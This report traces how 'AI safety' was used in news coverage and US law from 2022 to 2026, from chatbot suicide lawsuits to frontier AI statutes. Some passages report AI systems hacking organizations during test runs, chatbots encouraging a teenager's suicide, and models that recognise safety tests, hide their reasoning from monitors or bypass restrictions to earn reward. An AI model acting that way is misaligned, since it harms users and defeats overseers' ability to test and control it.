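Making Science Public (2024), a blog on science and society, charted "AI safety" in the news database Nexis and found that its use in English-language news rose sharply soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The chart dates from the week of the Seoul AI safety summit in May 2024, so it ends months before the first lawsuit blaming an AI company for a suicide. It also shows only how much the term was used, not which dangers the stories covered.

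*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news articles from six regions by type of risk. Societal risks came up in 52.2% of the European articles, legal or rights-related risks in 34.3%, and existential threats in 9.0%. No region had a higher share of articles on existential threats. So catastrophe got little attention in AI coverage even before chatbots and teenagers became a major subject. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, in which a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risk for most of a decade, because reporters can write about bias, jobs or privacy without using the phrase.

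*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa, India and Israel, found that the press concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental risks and paid less attention to risks from human-computer interaction. Risk researchers usually classify harm from trusting or depending on a chatbot as a human-computer interaction risk. The study appeared in July 2025, a month before the chatbot stories that changed the coverage.

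Other counts track incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that entries in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025. That rise could come from more harm or from more reporters looking for it. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of this problem by tracking each theme's share of coverage. It sorts incidents into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some gained visibility while others lost it. But a story about a chatbot and a suicide falls under the same theme whether or not it uses the phrase "AI safety", so even a large rise in child-safety incidents would not show that the phrase had changed its meaning.

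### From the Setzer lawsuit to the Senate hearing

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent his final months in a virtual romantic and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026). Garcia described her case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. She agreed to settle with the company and Google in January 2026. Neither side needed a theory of AI safety to argue the case, because a wrongful death claim concerns a product, a victim and a company's conduct.

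Specialists still disagreed about what "AI safety" meant. Some experts who spoke to Axios in February 2025 wanted it to cover deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. One of them thought that British work on stopping AI from generating child abuse images was continuing even as the government moved away from the word "safety". Official safety work therefore already included protecting children, but the concern was what people could make with a model rather than what a model might tell a lonely teenager.

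Two months later, Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion apps. "Social AI companions are not safe for kids," said its chief executive, James Steyer. Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025) reported this alongside the government's push for AI in schools and called the people demanding better safeguards "child safety advocates". People talk about toys and car seats in the same way, calling the product "safe" and speaking of the child's "safety".

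Two stories in August 2025 drew much more attention to the issue. On August 14, Reuters reported on an internal Meta policy document that let the company's chatbots engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and describe a child's body as "a work of art". Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Less than two weeks later, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and the family replies that those prompts were easy to get around by design. The Guardian's headline, "Teen killed himself after 'months of encouragement from ChatGPT', lawsuit claims", did not mention safety.

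The Meta story did appear under the name "AI safety" in one place, the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, in an issue titled *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The center belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp and is best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Its coverage is weak evidence of what the editors meant by "AI safety", because the newsletter also covers general AI news and the same item dealt with a reorganisation of Meta's AI division.

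On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the inquiry as a way to protect children online. This grouped chatbots with social media and children's privacy, issues the commission had worked on for years.

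Five days later, Garcia testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing whose title referred to the harm done by AI chatbots. Torney (2025), the witness for Common Sense Media, came closest to using the term "AI safety" when he told senators that his organisation and a Stanford mental health laboratory had done some of the most comprehensive "independent safety testing of AI chatbots" to date. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers to check leading platforms for sexual content, dangerous advice and responses to self-harm, eating disorders and mental health crises. Researchers who test whether a model will help build a weapon use much the same method, posing as the user they worry about and recording what the model does. This similarity may be part of the reason both fields came to use the word "safety".

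In all four episodes, officials and reporters could use older phrases. "Child safety" and "online safety" were tied to laws, agencies and advocacy groups that existed before chatbots, and readers understood them immediately. This probably explains why so much coverage of chatbots and teenagers didn't use the phrase "AI safety". The large volume of that coverage is therefore weak evidence about how people used the phrase.

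Commentators in early 2026 disagreed over whether these harms belonged to AI safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) contrasts the "exotic flavors of risk" that AI safety researchers study, such as bioattacks and autonomous cyberattacks, with teenage suicide, which it calls one of the first harms that language models actually caused. It calls the policy response "child safety". Dash (2026), in *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI?*, wrote that Google had one of the world's most experienced "AI safety research teams" before it cut the people who had warned about the risks of its models. He probably means its Ethical AI group, whose two leaders Google forced out in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on language models. If so, he applied "AI safety" in hindsight to people who had worked under another name, and implied that they would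 have insisted on protecting children.

### How companies use the word

Reporters take some of their vocabulary from the companies they cover. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote about safety in public. They searched each company's website through Google for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results and discarded duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. This left 75 documents: 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion or interpretive pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two researchers developed the codes on randomly chosen documents, and one then coded the whole set. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how writing establishes authority and assigns responsibility. It does not measure how often a company used "safety"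 in one sense or another.

The companies applied the idea of safety to biased output, misinformation, customer data, bioweapons and models that deceive their developers. Anthropic gave "sycophancy and a stated desire for power" as examples of behaviour that a model's designers had not intended. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with a deluded man about his neighbours, while a desire for power is what people worried about loss of control fear most. For a company that trains models, both are faults in the same product, so it has little reason to separate the two senses of "safety".

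The companies drew their comparisons mostly from high-risk industries. Anthropic compared evaluating models to monitoring radiation in nuclear power stations and test-flying new aircraft. Google cited the history of genetic engineering, nuclear technology and space exploration. It also used household examples, such as a cleaning robot that removes visible dirt by hiding it under the carpet, to explain how a system can meet its target and still fail.

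These documents described users as having duties as well as needing protection. Google warned of users who trust a system too much, and its policy on prohibited uses makes them partly responsible for safe use. De and colleagues found that the companies assigned responsibility to themselves, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would face consequences when someone was harmed, a question that Garcia and the Raines took to court.

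Some of the study's readings are harsher than the documents require. Google wrote that for some contentious uses of AI, it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set the standards. De and colleagues interpret this as a way to reinforce Google's authority over all the routine cases, but the statement could as easily be a concession. They acknowledge that their method is interpretive and that their findings don't generalize.

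De and colleagues finished collecting documents by July 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, and did not include Meta or Character Technologies, so their study can't show whether the scandals changed how companies talked. It does show that three leading developers already used "safety" broadly. A later company statement about teenagers and safety would therefore not by itself be evidence of a new meaning. The researchers also describe an OpenAI blueprint for teenagers' AI literacy as treating literacy as a key part of AI safety.

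Technical work was much narrower than the news coverage, with little attention paid to mental health, addiction and the loss of skills. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in the technical documentation of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Developers had considered hate speech, sexual content and child abuse material from early on, and they paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons over the last two years. They rarely addressed the other three subjects. In 2025, more than 2,000 of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned cognitive or mental health, including two on addiction.

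The searches covered only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that discussed dependence outside them. Chalkidis and Søgaard also left loss of control out of their categories, so their figures cannot be used to compare the two main senses of "AI safety". The figures still make it unlikely that AI researchers had redefined their field around vulnerable users by the end of 2025. Very few technical papers had addressed the harm at the centre of the Senate hearing, in which a chatbot becomes a child's confidant and encourages suicide.

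### Agents, a resignation and an accord

From July 2026, the news also covered events that fit the catastrophic-risk sense of AI safety. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them by date. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On July 30, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on August 5, and Google admitted to three on September 18, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. None of the victims was a user in the sense that Adam Raine was, and nobody reported damage near the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. Reporters treated the break-ins as safety stories because the systems had done things their developers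 did not want and had not prevented.

The debate then moved from hacking to control of AI. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25. Four days later, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events and reports that Trump had earlier dismissed "AI safety warnings" as a hoax. It doesn't explain the phrase, but from the context, the warnings are about humans losing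 control of AI.

The same article uses "child online safety bills" for 13 measures that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on September 10, including rules for companion chatbots. Newsom's office made a similar distinction. On September 9, it used the term "AI safeguards" to announce laws on independent evaluators and auditors of AI, and the next day it used "child safety" to announce the chatbot and social media laws. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, attended the second signing with a photograph of her son.

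Other reporters also covered the chatbot laws as protection for children. The headlines of Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) both pair chatbots with social media. When New York passed its own law in October, Engadget published Holt's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* (2026), and the ABC News site carried the wire story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a think tank paper from August, comes closer to the phrase "AI safety", but its title also mentions children.

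Without such a qualifier, the phrase usually meant control of advanced systems. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, from late November, is about models that might hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, or learn to bypass restrictions because doing so earns a higher score in training. KTVU, a television station in the San Francisco area, used the headings "Safety issues" and "Calls for safety" in its report that Amodei would delay training a new model by at least six weeks. KTVU has a general audience, so its report is better evidence of ordinary usage than a newsletter for AI policy professionals.

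These reporters used "AI safety" without explaining it, which is further evidence that the protection of users has not replaced the older sense of catastrophic risk. The phrase probably didn't return to that sense in 2026 either, because most of the chatbot coverage in 2025 had used other terms. More likely, coverage of both subjects grew, each under a label that reporters already used. The catastrophic-risk sense became more common in general news because there were suddenly events to report.

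A few headlines can't show whether the default meaning of "AI safety" shifted during 2025 and then shifted back. Searches for chatbots and children will turn up "child safety", and searches for dangerous models will turn up "AI safety", so examples found this way exaggerate how separately the two terms are used. Campaigners also used "AI safety" to mean protecting children, as Common Sense Media had in its fight against the federal ban on state laws, and reporters who quoted them would have passed that usage on to readers.

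The broadening of the term is easier to see on sites that sort news by topic. The aggregator AIAIAI.FYI has a page called *AI Safety*, described as covering "risks from advanced AI and the work to reduce them". In December 2026, the page carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers. A few entries down were Amazon's removal of unapproved chatbot toys for children and an estimate that AI had written 42% of LinkedIn posts in July. An editor, or perhaps a program, seems to have put almost any bad news about AI under the heading. The page's definition is narrower than its contents, the reverse of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini found in researchers who defined AI safety broadly and practised it narrowly.

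Some of the people and groups involved also worked on both subjects. Senator Adam Schiff and three colleagues introduced a bill on children's chatbot accounts in April 2026. In December, his office announced a bill to license advanced models, calling it a "major AI safety package" in a press release linked in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On November 12, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they called an "unlawful path to disaster". The claim was about loss of control, the Center for AI Safety reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. One of the plaintiffs, Heat Initiative, had become known for campaigning against child sexual abuse material on technology platforms.

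## Two kinds of AI safety in American legislation

American legislators have written two kinds of AI law, which correspond fairly closely to the two senses of "AI safety". Chatbot laws protect people who talk to chatbots, especially children. Frontier laws apply to developers of the most powerful models and aim to prevent catastrophes that could hurt anyone. By December 2026, California and New York had enacted laws of both kinds, and Illinois had enacted a frontier law. Congress had considered bills of both kinds but enacted none.

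### Chatbot laws

New York regulated companion chatbots before California did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). New York's first law took effect in November 2025 and covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship, partly by remembering earlier conversations. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. They must also have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026).

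California's SB 243 has a similar core. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, describes the harm as "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how companion chatbots respond to talk of suicide. The law applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, including a small company that builds its app on someone else's model. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data.

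After the governor signed SB 243, the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill, released a statement in which Megan Garcia said it would stop companion chatbots from discussing suicide with children and vulnerable people. The bill's text on LegiScan is more modest. It requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing such content, so a company whose protocol fails in one conversation could argue that it still complied. Plaintiffs can test that argument in court, because the law lets an injured person sue for legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

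New York went further with a second law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. A chatbot may not claim to be human, flatter a minor, encourage secrecy or facilitate self-harm. It also may not use what a minor told it about their health or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the law covers almost any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if it isn't marketed as a companion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. For example, the law bans chatbots from presenting opinions as their own to minors, which could apply when a teenager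 asks which of two essays is better.

The GUARD Act, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions. It defines an AI chatbot broadly, as software that gives adaptive answers to open-ended input, and an AI companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports that every chatbot user would need an account and would have to prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this could require age checks on search engines that use AI. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it could draw minors into sexual conduct. Biometric Update gives the maximum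 fine as $100,000 per offense, while Nhando gives it as $250,000.

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in April 2026, relies on parents instead. Children under 13 would need a parent-managed account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent. But the bill does not require companies to verify ages, so a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would mostly fall outside it. It covers only platforms whose primary function is providing a chatbot. Nhando thinks this could leave out chatbots built into larger apps.

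Nhando compared the two bills in May 2026 and pointed out that neither would require a company to do anything during a crisis. OpenAI, for instance, would not have had to act on the messages it allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's case. A month later, Curtis and Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which addresses that gap. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), providers would have to offer crisis resources immediately and promptly notify parents when a minor is at risk of imminent harm, including suicidal thoughts. They would also have to assess risks before giving children access and undergo an independent child safety audit every year.

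### Frontier laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, depends mostly on documents that companies write themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The state sets no minimum standard for the thresholds, but a company must follow the framework it publishes.

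Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger to the authorities. Apart from those employee protections, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaching its duties, for at most $1 million per violation. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue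 for any of them.

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from releasing any model that the developer itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word and omits the ban on release.

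The amended act is still a little stricter than SB 53. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the ten subjects, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners to operate a frontier model in New York, and it must help pay for the office that enforces the act. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The act states that it gives private individuals no right to sue.

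Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, follows the same template. Its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition to California's and New York's frontier laws is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

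The table compares the enacted laws and the two Senate chatbot bills with the clearest penalties.

| Law or bill | Who must comply | Harm named | Main duties | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Anyone offering a companion chatbot in the state | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content for minors | Crisis protocol for all users; reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Offering the chatbot; for minors' rules, knowing the user's age | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
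| S9051B (New York, 2026) | Anyone offering generative AI with ongoing, adaptive responses | False intimacy, manipulation, self-harm, sexual content | No "unsafe" features for minors; age checks | A user under 18 | Attorney general can seek damages, shutdown and destruction of data |
| GUARD Act (Senate bill) | Anyone offering an AI chatbot, with stricter rules for companions | Sexual content, self-harm, violence | Age verification; no companions for minors; disclosure every 30 minutes | Opening or keeping an account | Criminal fines of up to $100,000 or $250,000, as accounts differ |
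| CHATBOT Act (Senate bill) | Platforms that mainly provide a chatbot | Emotional dependence, use hidden from parents | Parental accounts, consent and controls | The platform identifies a user as a minor | Federal, state and private suits; up to $5,000 per violation, tripled if willful |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on new models and incidents | Training or releasing a model; a critical incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
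| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, amended 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and faster reports | As in SB 53, plus operating in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53, plus faster reports and an annual outside audit | Closely follows SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

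Chatbot laws mostly regulate what a product does in a conversation, such as referring a suicidal user to a hotline, while frontier laws mostly regulate what a company writes down, publishes and reports. Under SB 53, a developer could in principle release a model it had rated dangerous, as long as its framework allowed the release and its public statements were true. The difference makes some sense, because legislators know what a chatbot should not say to a suicidal child, while experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is too dangerous to release.

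A family harmed by a violation can sue under SB 243, but only attorneys general can enforce the frontier developers' duties. SB 243 allows damages of $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is higher, so a family whose child died could well recover more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. California and New York exempt frontier developers' incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, whereas California will post SB 243's crisis figures online.

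The two kinds of legislation have started to use some of the same tools. Adam's Law (SB 1119), which California's governor signed in September 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to undergo outside child safety audits and to have crisis protocols and parental controls, according to Lau and colleagues. Illinois will use risk assessments followed by independent audits to oversee frontier developers, and the SAFE KIDS Act would use the same process for chatbot providers. But the auditors would look for different things, since compliance with a bioweapons protocol doesn't show whether a chatbot will flatter a lonely child.

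### One model under both kinds of law

Suppose a large company offers a general-purpose assistant in California. The assistant remembers past conversations, and the company trained the model behind it with more than 10^26 operations. A 15-year-old girl in Sacramento has been telling the assistant for weeks that she wants to die. The same model is good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

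Whether SB 243 protects the girl depends first on whether the assistant is a companion chatbot. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The company might reply that it sells a productivity tool, but this assistant can plainly hold a personal conversation over several weeks. *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, warns that the law may cover some chatbots not designed for purely social use. If the law applies, the company must have a protocol to keep the assistant from producing suicidal content, and must refer the girl to a crisis service when she expresses suicidal thoughts.

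Those duties apply whatever age she gave when she signed up. The break reminders and the limits on sexual material apply only if the company knows she is a minor, so she could lose both by giving a false birth date. SB 243 doesn't require the company to end the conversation, notify her parents or bring in a human. If she is injured because the company had no protocol, she or her family can sue.

SB 53 gives her almost nothing, since one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. One possible opening is that the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The law doesn't define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that a model which encouraged her suicide against its developer's instructions was out of control. The company would reply that giving a bad answer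 is not the same as escaping human control, and it would probably win. Even if it lost, the result would be a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 243 does not apply to the cyberattack, because the victim of a hacked hospital network is not a chatbot user. SB 53's clause about "expert-level assistance" covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it does not apply here either. SB 53 does cover a cyberattack if the model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evades the control of its developer or user, but only if the incident also passes the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion.

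If a criminal uses an AI assistant to write the code for an attack but directs the attack himself, the risk seems to fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage he does. This is so even though the preamble lists AI-enabled hacking and malicious uses among the dangers the law is meant to address. A company can still choose to cover such attacks in its framework. The attorney general might then be able to penalize it for breaking its own rules, although a defense lawyer would point out that the law defines a framework as a way to manage catastrophic risks.

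If the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself on a large enough scale, SB 53 applies in full. The company must have a process for assessing this danger, apply its safeguards, publish a summary of the results and report incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours. None of these laws requires the company to make the model worse at hacking.

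Several things fall outside both SB 243 and SB 53:

- A cyberattack that a human directs, or that costs a few million dollars. Ordinary criminal law would still punish the hacker.
- Intervention in the girl's conversation beyond a referral, such as a call to her parents.
- Any check on whether both dangers have the same cause. If long conversations wear down the model's safeguards, the girl and the hacker may be exploiting the same weakness, but neither law makes the company look for it.

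The girl would be better protected in New York once S9051B takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers general assistants, requires operators to check ages, and bans chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves or keep the conversations secret. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would keep her off the assistant only if a court or regulator considered it an AI companion. The SAFE KIDS Act, also a federal bill, would require the company to notify her parents. None of these measures would affect the cyberattack.

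### How far the bills have got

The most quoted count of chatbot bills comes from ITIF, which counted nearly 100 state "chatbot-specific bills" by August 2026, along with several federal bills. The count is of introduced bills, and many introduced bills never become law. It also leaves out broader child-safety bills that mention chatbots in one clause. ITIF uses the total to warn of a patchwork of state rules. A large number helps that argument, but nothing suggests that ITIF inflated the count.

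Two law firms, Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine, count Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. "Comprehensive" here means following the pattern of California's SB 53, so a narrower law on one frontier risk wouldn't count.

The nearly 100 and the three are not directly comparable, because one figure counts introduced bills and the other counts enacted laws. By December 2026, California and New York alone had enacted at least four chatbot laws (SB 243, Adam's Law and New York's two companion laws) and two frontier laws, a much smaller difference than the one between 100 and three. Counting other states' chatbot laws would widen the gap.

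In Congress, the two kinds of bills differ in how far they have advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. On June 29, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety measures, 267 to 117 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Most of the package covers products other than chatbots, with rules on disappearing messages and age checks for pornography, but it would also require chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

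The House and Senate agreed on protecting children but not on how to do it. The House left out the duty of care that Senate supporters of online safety legislation want, and Senator Maria Cantwell called the result "bad legislation with a good title". In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". By December, the two chambers had not agreed on a common text.

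Federal frontier bills had not got as far, and some were only weeks old when alarm over AI peaked in September 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists two House bills introduced in July: the FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of frontier developers, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep a way to shut down advanced systems. It also lists plans that sponsors had announced but not yet introduced, including a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

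Two senators tried to speed up legislation that month by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless somebody objects. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States and leave companies in charge of using it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

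On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for the same treatment for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election.

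The two objections don't show how many senators would have voted for either bill, because one senator can stop a request for unanimous consent. The GUARD Act's 22 votes do show support, but only in committee, and by December the full Senate had not passed that bill either. All of these bills expire if they don't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress's likely debates on AI.

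### Whether legislators treated the two as one subject

Legislators generally addressed the two subjects in separate laws. California's SB 53 and SB 243 share a definition of artificial intelligence and little else. SB 53 has frontier developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, while SB 243 has chatbot operators report to the Office of Suicide Prevention. New York assigned its frontier law to the Department of Financial Services and its newest chatbot law to the attorney general. Utah's HB 286 was unusual in covering both child protection and catastrophic risk.

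The laws' wording differs in the same way. RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education, and Illinois called its law the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" leaves out nearly every harm that a chatbot does to its user. The chatbot statutes also use the language of safety. New York bans "unsafe" features, and SAFE KIDS stands for "Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety". In that title, however, "safety" refers to kids rather than AI.

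Sponsors followed the same habit when they described their bills. Curtis said the SAFE KIDS Act would "protect children online" and asked for clear standards on "transparency, accountability, and child safety". Warner said of the GUARD Act that it was time for "clear guardrails" to protect children from manipulative chatbots. Neither called his chatbot bill "AI safety" in these statements. Schiff sponsored both kinds of bill. When he introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, he spoke of keeping children "free from harm", while his office reserved "AI safety package" for his December bill to license advanced models.

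In Illinois, "AI safety" referred to the frontier law, SB 315. Illinois Senate Democrats wrote about it under the headline *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". MultiState, which tracks state legislation for clients, used "AI safety bill" to distinguish the RAISE Act from bills on algorithmic discrimination.

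The clearest use of "AI safety" for a chatbot law came from outside government, when Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's S9051B "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Steyer limited the claim to kids, but he still put the chatbot law in the same category as laws about catastrophe, which the sponsors of the federal chatbot bills did not do. His organization had already used the phrase this way in its 2025 campaign against the federal ban on state AI laws.

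The two groups of legislators overlap more than their laws do. Warner co-sponsored the GUARD Act and wrote one of the bills blocked in September. Cruz blocked Warner's bill, though five months earlier he had introduced the CHATBOT Act to protect children from chatbots. Child protection bills are also not always more bipartisan than frontier AI bills. LegiScan lists SB 243 as a partisan bill with seven Democratic sponsors, while LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the Illinois frontier bill as broadly bipartisan. Those labels reflect who sponsored a bill, which is only a rough guide to who voted for it.

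In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its chairs, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Members plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. They probably had in mind events like the break-in at Hugging Face rather than a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, which might count as a malfunction but would hardly require intelligence contacts to investigate.

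## Child protection in the fight over state AI laws

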